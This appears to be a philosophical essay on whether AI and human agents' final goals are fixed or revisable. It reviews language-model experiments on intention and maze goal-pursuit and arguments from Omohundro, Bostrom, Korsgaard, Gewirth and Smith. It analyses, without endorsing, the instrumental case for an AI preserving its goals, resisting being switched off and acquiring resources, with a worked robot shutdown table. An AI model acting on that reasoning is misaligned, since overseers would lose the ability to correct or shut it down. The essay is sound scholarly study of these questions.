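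The evidence for language models consists of individual conversations with GPT-4, a model from 2023, with no reported success rates. In one, a user thinks he is having a heart attack and asks whether to chew an aspirin. GPT-4 tells him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he adds that an ambulance is already on its way, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin. By the test, its first answer was intended to get him medical help.

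In another conversation, the researchers instruct GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hints at a long yellow fruit, and stops once the user has mentioned a banana. If the user mentions an apple instead, it keeps hinting, so it wasn't trying to make the user say "apple". The researchers then add that the user will say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 steers the user towards "monkey" first, then towards "banana" once the user has said it.

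Like the original definition, the test counts both means and ends as intended. But comparing two interventions could show which word was the means to the other. GPT-4 still has a reason to elicit "banana" if the user has already said "monkey", but it should have no further reason to elicit "monkey" if he has already said "banana". In general, an agent has no reason to pursue a means once its end is guaranteed, but it still has a reason to pursue the end once the means is guaranteed. This would show that "monkey" was for the sake of "banana", but not that GPT-4 wanted "banana" for its own sake, since it was trying to elicit that word only after being told to.

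Ward and colleagues also describe a case in which the test may go wrong. A user asks GPT-4 to translate a French text that explains how to make C-4, an explosive, and GPT-4 translates it. When the user adds that he already knows how to make C-4, GPT-4 refuses. Fixing the outcome changed its behaviour, so the test implies that it had intended to teach him to make explosives. Perhaps GPT-4 hadn't recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, or perhaps it had, and the new sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the new sentence changed something besides the outcome it was supposed to fix.

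### Language models in a maze

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's responses can depend on subtle features of the prompt, which makes it harder to find out what the model prefers. If its choice changes when someone rephrases the question, the first answer is poor evidence of a stable preference. People's answers are also sensitive to how they are questioned, to some extent. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1983 study in which the order of the questions affected how people assessed their own values.

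Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, watched what a model did rather than asking about its preferences. They described small mazes in text to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and told it to find its way to a goal square. It did worse in larger and more complicated mazes, but rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference to any of their measures. So the model's pursuit of the goal was fairly stable under changes that shouldn't matter, at least in this narrow setting.

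The researchers also came close to removing the link between a means and an end. In one maze, the model had to fetch a key to open a locked door that blocked its way, and it picked up the key in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model picked it up in 17% of runs. Its tendency to pick up the key therefore depended mostly on the door.

The remaining 17% is harder to explain. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. In support of this, 75% of the moves that took it off the best route were towards the key, but we would also need to know how many wrong moves would go that way by chance. A third maze had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% when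 there was no key. A small attraction to keys for their own sake would explain these results, but so would a mistaken belief that the key might be needed.

To separate mistakes from goals, Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. It identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the reconstructed one. Many of the model's errors may therefore come from an inaccurate picture of the maze and not from a failure to aim for the goal.

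However, even if a network can read a map from the model's activity, the model may not use that map. When Arghal and colleagues altered the activity in a single layer at the places in the text where they had read the map, the model's moves didn't change. The moves changed only when the researchers altered all the layers at once, and only at certain other places. The researchers leave open whether the map they decoded causes the model's choices.

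Language models may also hold on to a means after it has served its purpose. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift, gave models a goal in their initial instructions, had them work on an instrumental goal for a while, and then checked whether they still followed the original one. In one version of the experiment, the longer models worked on the instrumental goal, the more the goals they stated at the end differed from the original, and their behaviour drifted too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, never stated a drifted goal in 240 runs. The drift resembles what Wang calls goal alienation, but a model might also drift by continuing the pattern of the conversation so far, without acquiring a new goal. One could tell these apart by obstructing the instrumental goal and seeing whether the model looks for another way to achieve it.

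The maze experiment gives the best evidence so far that a language model can treat one thing as a means to another. It doesn't show that reaching the goal square is a final goal, because the model is following an instruction to go there. Researchers could test this by withdrawing the instruction halfway through the maze and changing nothing else. If the model then stopped, its goal of reaching the square would have depended on the instruction.

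## Whether any goal is absolute

An agent may want something for its own sake and still give up that goal later, and other agents may have no reason to share it. To call the goal absolute, we would have to show that nothing could make the agent revise it, or that every agent ought to pursue it.

### Why an agent might protect its goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies they have unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One is to preserve their final goals. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist talked it into wanting to burn them, it would spend its future working against what it wants now.

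The argument treats a change of goals as an action like any other. The agent compares the expected utility of changing with that of staying the same, and it uses its present utilities to do so:

EU(change) = Σ P(O | change) × U_now(O)

The new goals affect this sum only by changing what the agent would do later, which changes the probabilities. Suppose the book lover expects to save 100 books if it keeps its goal and to burn 100 if it adopts the arsonist's. Each book saved has a utility of 1, and each book burnt has a utility of −1. Keeping the goal is then worth 100, and changing it is worth −100. The arsonist's utilities would reverse these figures, but the agent doesn't have those utilities when it decides.

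The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this kind of self-protection "goal-content integrity". He thinks it may be more important than survival for a computer program, because a program that can copy itself or move to another machine doesn't need any particular copy to survive, as long as something goes on pursuing its goals. The argument applies only to final goals, since an intelligent agent should change its instrumental goals whenever it learns of better means.

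Even so, such an agent's final goals are open to revision, because keeping them is only a means to achieving them. Suppose a rich collector offers to save 500 books if the book lover gives up its interest in books. If the book lover trusts the collector, it should accept, because it expects 500 books to be saved if it changes its goal and only 100 if it doesn't.

Omohundro and Bostrom both describe exceptions of this kind. An agent might adopt a desire to punish anyone who harms it, even when doing so sets back its other goals, and reveal this desire so that others leave it alone. It might start to value keeping its promises for their own sake, so that others will make deals with it. To save memory, it might delete the part of its utility function that covers situations it will probably never meet. People also knowingly change their final goals. Bostrom's example is someone who may not particularly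 like children but decides to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake.

The argument also requires an agent that chooses by expected utility. Omohundro defends this assumption with the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. She could drive in circles forever, using up time and energy without ending up better off by her own standards. He thinks a self-improving system would remove such weaknesses. But consistency at each moment doesn't require an agent to keep the same preferences over time. Someone can have consistent preferences on Monday and different, equally consistent ones on Friday.

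The agent must also know what its goals are and foresee how a change would affect its behaviour. If designers bury a system's goals in a complicated algorithm, the system would first have to work out what they are. Bostrom suggests that people often let their values drift because they don't know precisely what they value. Finally, the agent's goals must concern the future. Someone who wants only to finish tonight's crossword has no reason to mind what she will want tomorrow.

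### Losing a goal and finding out what it requires

Suppose Ines wants to be a good friend for its own sake. She could lose this goal through a head injury that leaves her indifferent to other people. She could keep it but discover that being a good friend means telling her friend something unwelcome. Or she could decide that she has been wrong to care so much about friendship, and so give up the goal.

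Omohundro's argument gives an agent a reason to guard against accidents like the head injury. He expects self-improving systems to think carefully before altering their own code, because a mistake that subtly changed their goals could spoil everything they do afterwards. But the precautions might fail. Brainwashers could still change Beth's values, and a program like NARS could still lose track of what a goal was for.

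Engineers usually call a machine autonomous if it can pursue a given goal without human guidance. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) uses the word for a machine that can also decide for itself what its final goal will be. He argues against what he calls the "finality argument", that a rational agent will never change its final goal. He objects that the argument separates an agent's goal from its understanding of the world, although the agent can interpret the goal only by using that understanding. The argument gives an agent no reason to avoid learning what its goal requires, since it can hardly achieve the goal otherwise. Yet he points out that this learning can change the agent's behaviour as much as a new goal would.

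In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Steve Petersen (2016) considers a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom uses this example to show how a harmless-sounding goal could lead a sufficiently powerful machine to turn everything, including people, into paperclips. Petersen asks what would count as a paperclip. The machine has to decide whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, and clips so flimsy that they would snap at once. It also has to decide whether something is still a paperclip when there is no paper left to clip and nobody left to clip it. If it isn't, the machine has a reason to leave the paper and the people alone.

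Petersen allows that designers might avoid such questions by specifying an alloy, a shape and a range of sizes. Totschnig thinks that even this wouldn't fix the goal permanently. Scientists define the metre as the distance light travels in a vacuum in a fraction of a second, so the definition depends on their theories about light and time. If those theories turned out to be confused, the machine would have to reinterpret its instructions or abandon them. Someone who found an old order to collect phlogiston, which chemists once thought burning things released, would have a similar problem. She could conclude that the order is impossible to carry out, or try to work out what its author would have wanted if he had known modern chemistry.

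Defenders of the finality argument can reply that the machine still has the goal of making paperclips, whatever it learns about them. Totschnig answers that for practical purposes the machine would be deciding what its goal was. This is right about prediction, since a designer can't predict what a machine will do without knowing how it will interpret its goal. Whether the goal itself has changed depends on how much the original goal specified. If Ines wants to see her friend and learns that the friend has moved to Toronto, she has only learned how to achieve what she already wanted. But she may never have had a view on whether a video call would count, in which case she is partly choosing what to want when she decides that it does.

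Petersen thinks most final goals are unsettled in this way, and that a designer couldn't write a complex one into a machine in advance, so the machine would have to learn it. This leads to a problem he calls "Hume's dilemma". If an agent changes its final goal for a reason, the goal must have fallen short of some other standard, and that standard was its real final goal. If it changes the goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and the agent hasn't learned anything.

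Petersen answers that the standard can be coherence, which is definite enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal. Suppose the machine understands its goal in a way that both requires and forbids clips shorter than 20 nanometres. It has to resolve the conflict, and it can do so by considering its other goals and beliefs without treating any of them as fixed. Petersen thinks people reason like this too. Dickens's Scrooge, for example, comes to value good cheer more than money. Even if we say that he had always wanted happiness and had found a better means to it, "happiness" is so vague that working out what it consists in is hardly different from acquiring new final goals.

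I think this avoids the dilemma, because someone can remove a contradiction from her goals without having a further goal of being consistent, just as she can remove one from her beliefs. But coherence depends only on the goals and beliefs an agent already has. Scrooge can find that his goals conflict and still have more than one way to reconcile them.

### Giving up a goal for a reason

Totschnig also argues that an agent with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are, and so would know that a goal is irrelevant unless some value supports it. Such an agent would pursue a goal its designers gave it only if its own values supported that goal. He considers four accounts of where values come from: the objective world, reason, evolution and the agent's own will. He thinks that on each account we should expect the agent to replace its original goal once it found values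 in that source.

This assumes that an agent will stop wanting something once it believes that nothing justifies wanting it. People don't always stop. For example, a smoker can think cigarettes are worthless and still want them. Bostrom's paperclip maker might likewise understand that philosophers demand a justification for goals, but not see this as a reason to change its own. Totschnig could reply that the paperclip maker then doesn't fully understand goals, but he would need to explain why that would stop it from making paperclips.

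Michael Smith's *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024) explains in more detail how reasons could count against a final goal. Smith holds that we can criticise an intrinsic desire without calling it false, because it may not fit with the agent's other attitudes. Bernard Williams had observed that we can criticise someone who fails to want something he would want if he vividly imagined it. Smith explains this as a lack of coherence. Someone who is delighted whenever he pictures living near his grandchildren, but isn't disposed to do anything about it, has only part of what makes up a desire. Smith also thinks some intrinsic desires can be criticised if they aren't suitably general or don't form a unified set.

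Derek Parfit describes a man whose preferences seem to fail the test of generality. The man cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays. On Monday, he would choose agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit thinks these preferences are irrational, and Bostrom replies that the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning.

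Petersen doubts this, and borrows a version of the case from Sharon Street. Hortense books a painful operation for Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and cancel it, so she may need to hire thugs to drag her there. Petersen thinks she is more like two agents in conflict than one agent with an odd preference. Her planning on any given day may still be flawless, which is all that Bostrom claims, but her goals are inconsistent over time.

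Even if we can criticise a goal, the agent may not revise it. A book lover that chose all its attitudes by expected utility would make its desires more general only if doing so saved books. But people rarely choose to change their goals in this way. They notice that they care about one thing and not about another just like it, and they begin to care about both or neither, without having to calculate that the change will help them achieve what they wanted before. The finality argument concerns changes that an agent decides to make, so it doesn't rule out changes like these. It does show why an agent might try to prevent them. A woman who values her faith above everything may refuse to read a book that she thinks could weaken it.

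Whether an agent's final goals are open to revision therefore depends on how it forms them. Its goals may respond to criticism, as most people's do, or it may have a fixed utility function and protect it. Having a final goal does not require either.

### Korsgaard's argument from ends to rational nature

Whether every agent ought to pursue some goal is a separate question. Christine Korsgaard and other followers of Kant have tried to show that anyone who pursues anything at all is thereby committed to valuing rational beings. In their sense, a thing is objectively good if it is good without conditions, or if it is good under some condition that is met. Someone who regards her end as objectively good thinks she has sufficient reason to pursue it. Rational nature is the capacity to set ends. *The Guise of the Objectively Good* sets out the argument roughly as follows:

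1. Agents necessarily regard their ends as objectively good.
2. If they do, they necessarily regard their own rational nature as unconditionally good.
3. So agents necessarily regard their own rational nature as unconditionally good.
4. They regard it as good because it is rational nature, not because it is theirs.
5. If so, consistency requires them to regard everyone's rational nature as unconditionally good, or else to stop regarding their own that way.
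6. They can't stop, because of step 3.
7. So consistency requires them to regard everyone's rational nature as unconditionally good.

The argument for premise 2 starts from the fact that most ends are good only under a condition. Korsgaard holds that Ines's trip to Lisbon, for example, is good only because Ines has rationally chosen it. If we trace the conditions of its goodness back, we arrive at Ines's capacity to choose, which gives value to her ends and doesn't get its own value from anything else.

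*The Guise of the Objectively Good* rejects premise 1, partly because of the careless doctor who knew he should have asked about allergies. A defender could say that the doctor deceived himself into thinking his haste was fully justified. But on premise 1, he must already have regarded deceiving himself as objectively good, presumably as a means to something else he wanted. His existing values would then have supported his haste anyway, so he wouldn't have needed to deceive himself. Mark Twain's Huck Finn is also difficult to reconcile with premise 1. Huck feels morally obliged to return Jim to the slave-catchers, but he sympathises with Jim and helps him escape. He doesn't seem to think he has sufficient reason to do so.

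If the premise were weakened to the claim that agents sometimes regard their ends as objectively good, the argument would apply to people only on those occasions. *The Guise of the Objectively Good* suggests that these may also be the occasions when people already value everyone's capacity to set ends. If so, the argument would require nothing of them beyond what they were already doing.

The other premises are also open to doubt. A source of value need not be valuable in the same way, just as a queen can make people knights without being a knight. An egoist could reject premise 4 and say that each person's choices make things good only for that person. Even if the argument worked, it might only limit how agents may treat one another, without giving them all the same goal.

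Korsgaard also argued that simply having a consistent policy for acting commits an agent to morality. As Petersen notes, Allan Gibbard replied that we can imagine a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible.

### Gewirth's argument from action to freedom

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to reach a similar conclusion without assuming that agents regard their ends as good for everyone. His argument begins with what an agent needs in order to act:

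1. An agent acts for some purpose.
2. She therefore regards that purpose as good.
3. She can't achieve purposes by acting unless she has freedom and well-being.
4. She must therefore regard her own freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. She must therefore claim a right to them.
6. Her ground for this claim is just that she is an agent with purposes.
7. Every other agent has the same ground, so she must accept that they all have the same right.

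Critics have concentrated on the move from needing something to having a right to it, and on the move from one agent's right to everyone's. Regan (1999), in *Gewirth on Necessary Goods*, argues that Gewirth's reasoning already fails at step 4. Gewirth needs every agent to value the same broad freedom, including freedom to pursue many purposes she doesn't have. Otherwise, agents with different purposes would claim different things. Regan thinks an agent need value only the freedom her own purposes require.

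Regan's main example is Zeke, whose only purpose is to glorify the god Baal by performing certain rituals. Zeke needs nobody to interfere with his worship of Baal, but he doesn't need to be free to worship Marduk. Deryck Beyleveld, who defends Gewirth, would reply that freedom is a general capacity, so Zeke can't have the freedom he needs without also having the freedom he doesn't need. Regan finds this somewhat plausible, though mistaken, as a claim about the psychological capacity to choose. It is much less plausible as a claim about freedom from interference, since a government could easily let people paint their houses blue but not orange.

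Zeke may not even need the ability to choose. If Baal cares only that human bodies make the right movements at the right times, Zeke will be satisfied to have priests control his body through electrodes in his brain. He might prefer this to being free, because he could be too weak-willed to finish the ritual on his own.

Zeke needn't value his life either. Williams distinguished projects that give people a reason to stay alive from projects they have only as long as they are alive. Someone who wants to prove the Riemann hypothesis normally wants to live long enough to do it, but someone who would like to eat at every three-star restaurant in France may not want to live longer to do so. If Baal commands people to worship him only while they live, Zeke can be wholly devoted to Baal and indifferent to how long he lives.

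Regan's other example is Joan, who wants to be dead. Joan has to be alive to act for this goal, but she need not value being alive as a means to it, because if she were not alive, she would already have what she wants. This shows that an agent need not value everything she must have in order to act for her goal.

Joan needs to be able to end her life, and needs others not to stop her, so Gewirth is right that even she must value some aspects of her freedom. Which aspects an agent must value depends on what she wants, and Zeke and Joan have little in common. Supporters of Gewirth told Regan that his examples rely too much on fanatics, but an argument meant to bind every possible agent has to work for fanatics too.

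### Why care about being an agent?

Smith also wants to find reasons that bind every agent, but he starts from what makes someone a good example of an agent, not from what she needs. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that ideal reasoners would all end up with the same intrinsic desires. He now thinks that argument failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each consider the other's arguments and make their own views as coherent as they can. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, so their desires differ. We could not say which of them started from credible premises without already knowing what is desirable.

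Smith's new argument is that agents are a kind of thing with its own standard of success. Just as a good parasite gets plenty of nourishment from its host, a good agent is good at learning how to satisfy its desires and at satisfying them. Smith takes the ideal agent to be one that does what it has most reason to do, and would still do so if circumstances were different.

A Humean ideal agent, whose desires are merely coherent, general and unified, isn't very robust. What it wants at twenty may lead it to ruin its ability to get what it wants at forty. Other agents may get in its way, unless they happen to want compatible things or it is powerful enough to dominate them. Smith proposes that ideal agents have two further intrinsic desires: that everyone has the capacities to learn and to satisfy their desires, and that they themselves don't interfere with anyone's use of those capacities,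 unless that use interferes with others. He also proposes that ideal agents live among other ideal agents, where each agent's success depends less on luck. If an agent lacks one of these desires, others can criticise it for that, and it can use self-control to act as if it had the desire.

If this is right, every agent capable of having reasons has a reason to help others and not to interfere with them, whatever else it wants. Smith admits that he has shown only that this account of the ideal agent is better than the Humean one, not that it is the best. And although an agent clearly does better if others don't interfere with it, it is less clear that interfering with them makes it a worse agent, unless we have already decided to judge agents by how well they would all do together.

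We can also ask why anyone should try to be a good agent. Knowing what makes a good parasite doesn't give anyone a reason to become one. The philosopher David Enoch raised this problem in 2006 for constitutivism, the view that some aims or standards bind every agent because they are part of what it is to be an agent. He imagined someone who is happy to be a "shmagent", a being much like an agent but without the aims that constitutivists think all agents must have. If someone tells her that she isn't an agent, she can ask why she should care.

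Korsgaard used a similar question against her own opponents. According to Tanyi's *Circularity, Naturalism, and Desire-Based Reasons* (2017), she asks philosophers who believe in irreducible facts about reasons why an agent should care about those facts. They might answer that everyone has the end of doing what they have reason to do. But this presupposes that people have a reason to take the means to their ends, which is one of the facts in question. Tanyi argues that the same question arises for anyone who identifies reasons with facts about desires, including the desires people would have if they were idealised. If so, it arises for Smith, since someone could ask why her idealised self's desires should matter to her.

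Constitutivists reply that nobody can ask Enoch's question from outside agency. People can decline to play chess, but someone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already deliberating about what to do, and so is already an agent. Enoch answers that even if we can't avoid playing a game, it doesn't follow that we have a reason to win it. A prisoner whose guards force him to play chess may have no reason to care about checkmate.

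The reply is strongest for a minimal account of agency. If being an agent just means pursuing goals by means one believes will work, nobody who asks for reasons can easily opt out of being an agent. But Zeke, Joan and Caligula are all agents in this sense, so this account doesn't provide a goal they share. A richer one, such as Smith's account of the ideal agent, would. However, an agent who falls short of that ideal can still ask for reasons, so she can ask why she should try to meet it.

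### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. We can change the utilities in the formula for expected utility without changing the method of finding the best action. A planner that could work out how to cure a disease could use the same skill to count the grains of sand on a beach.

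He allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns what is possible, so it doesn't imply that designers could easily give a machine any goal they liked.

Hume's view that belief alone motivates no one supports the thesis, but the thesis doesn't depend on that view. Even if some beliefs about what is good could motivate an agent without any desire, a highly intelligent agent might never form those beliefs, or it might have desires strong enough to override them. Bostrom also thinks that some powerful planning systems might be so alien that they have nothing we would recognise as beliefs or desires.

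For the same reason, the thesis doesn't refute Korsgaard, Gewirth or Smith. Bostrom says there could be moral facts that any fully rational agent would grasp and act on. An agent might plan very well without being fully rational in that sense. So every agent could be bound to respect others even if some very intelligent ones never did. The thesis does rule out the hope that an agent will come to share our values just by becoming better at planning.

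Petersen thinks this hope may be justified for agents with complex goals. An agent that plans coherently has to cooperate with its future selves, and a program can also have copies and descendants that carry on its goals. Petersen thinks such a program would find no sharp line between these and other agents. It would also see that its relation to its designers is like its descendants' relation to it, so it would try to understand what the designers wanted. Other people shaped the designers, so it would eventually look for goals that made sense of everyone's. The paperclip maker would then make useful paperclips and leave people alone. Petersen gives about a 30% chance that any superintelligence would automatically become ethical, and admits that an agent with a very simple goal might not.

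I find the step from descendants back to designers the least convincing. An agent has a reason to make its descendants share its goals, because their actions will affect whether it achieves those goals. It doesn't have the same reason to adopt its designers' goals, unless its own goal refers to what they wanted. For example, children often understand exactly what their parents hoped for but want something else.

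### Goals that nearly every agent would share

Some goals are widespread because they are useful for so many others. An agent can have them without wanting them for their own sake, so they are not exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. Omohundro argues that even a robot built only to play chess would resist being turned off and would try to acquire more computers, and Bostrom thinks that agents with very different final goals would have instrumental reasons to do such things. The robot can't win games once someone has destroyed it, and extra computing power would help it win more of them. Survival and computing power would also help an agent that wants to make paperclips or calculate the digits of pi.

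Bostrom prefers not to call such goals drives, since that suggests an urge like hunger. Most adults have the goal of filing a tax return, because trouble with the tax office would interfere with almost anything else they want, but nobody thinks they have a drive to file one. Survival is a more confusing example because people usually also value it for its own sake, which an artificial agent need not do.

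We can see what an agent's survival is worth to it as a means by comparing its chances of success with and without it:

value of survival = [P(goal | it survives) − P(goal | it doesn't)] × value of the goal

Suppose a warehouse robot's only goal is for a certain parcel to arrive, and the arrival has a value of 100 to it. The table shows the value of staying switched on in several situations.

| Situation | Chance of delivery if it stays on | Chance of delivery if it is off | Value of staying on |
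|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else can deliver the parcel | 90% | 0% | 90 |
| An identical robot would take over | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| A better robot would take over | 90% | 98% | −8 |
| The parcel has certainly arrived | 100% | 100% | 0 |

This robot should want someone to switch it off if a better one is available. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes a more extreme case, in which the weaker of two AI systems with the same goals destroys itself so that the stronger can take control.

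The last row requires certainty, which an agent may never have. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could recount them and then check its counting. If the robot thinks that staying on to check would raise the chance of delivery from 99.99% to 100%, staying on is still worth 0.01. With no downside and no other goals, the robot would stay on. So a modest goal doesn't guarantee that an agent will stop wanting to survive or to acquire resources, but a small downside could make it stop.

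Resources are worth having only if the agent can use them and can get them without too much effort. Bostrom thinks that a very powerful agent without rivals could have reasons to keep expanding through space even if it cared only about its home planet, since it could use what it gathered to defend that planet. An agent with poor technology might find that expansion takes too many resources, and one that started late might find that others had already taken everything within reach. Intelligence can also take more resources than it is worth. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

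Some final goals conflict directly with these means. Joan wants to be dead, and an agent could want to use as few resources as possible or to be as unintelligent as possible. Zeke's devotion to Baal is compatible with staying alive but gives him no reason to try to.
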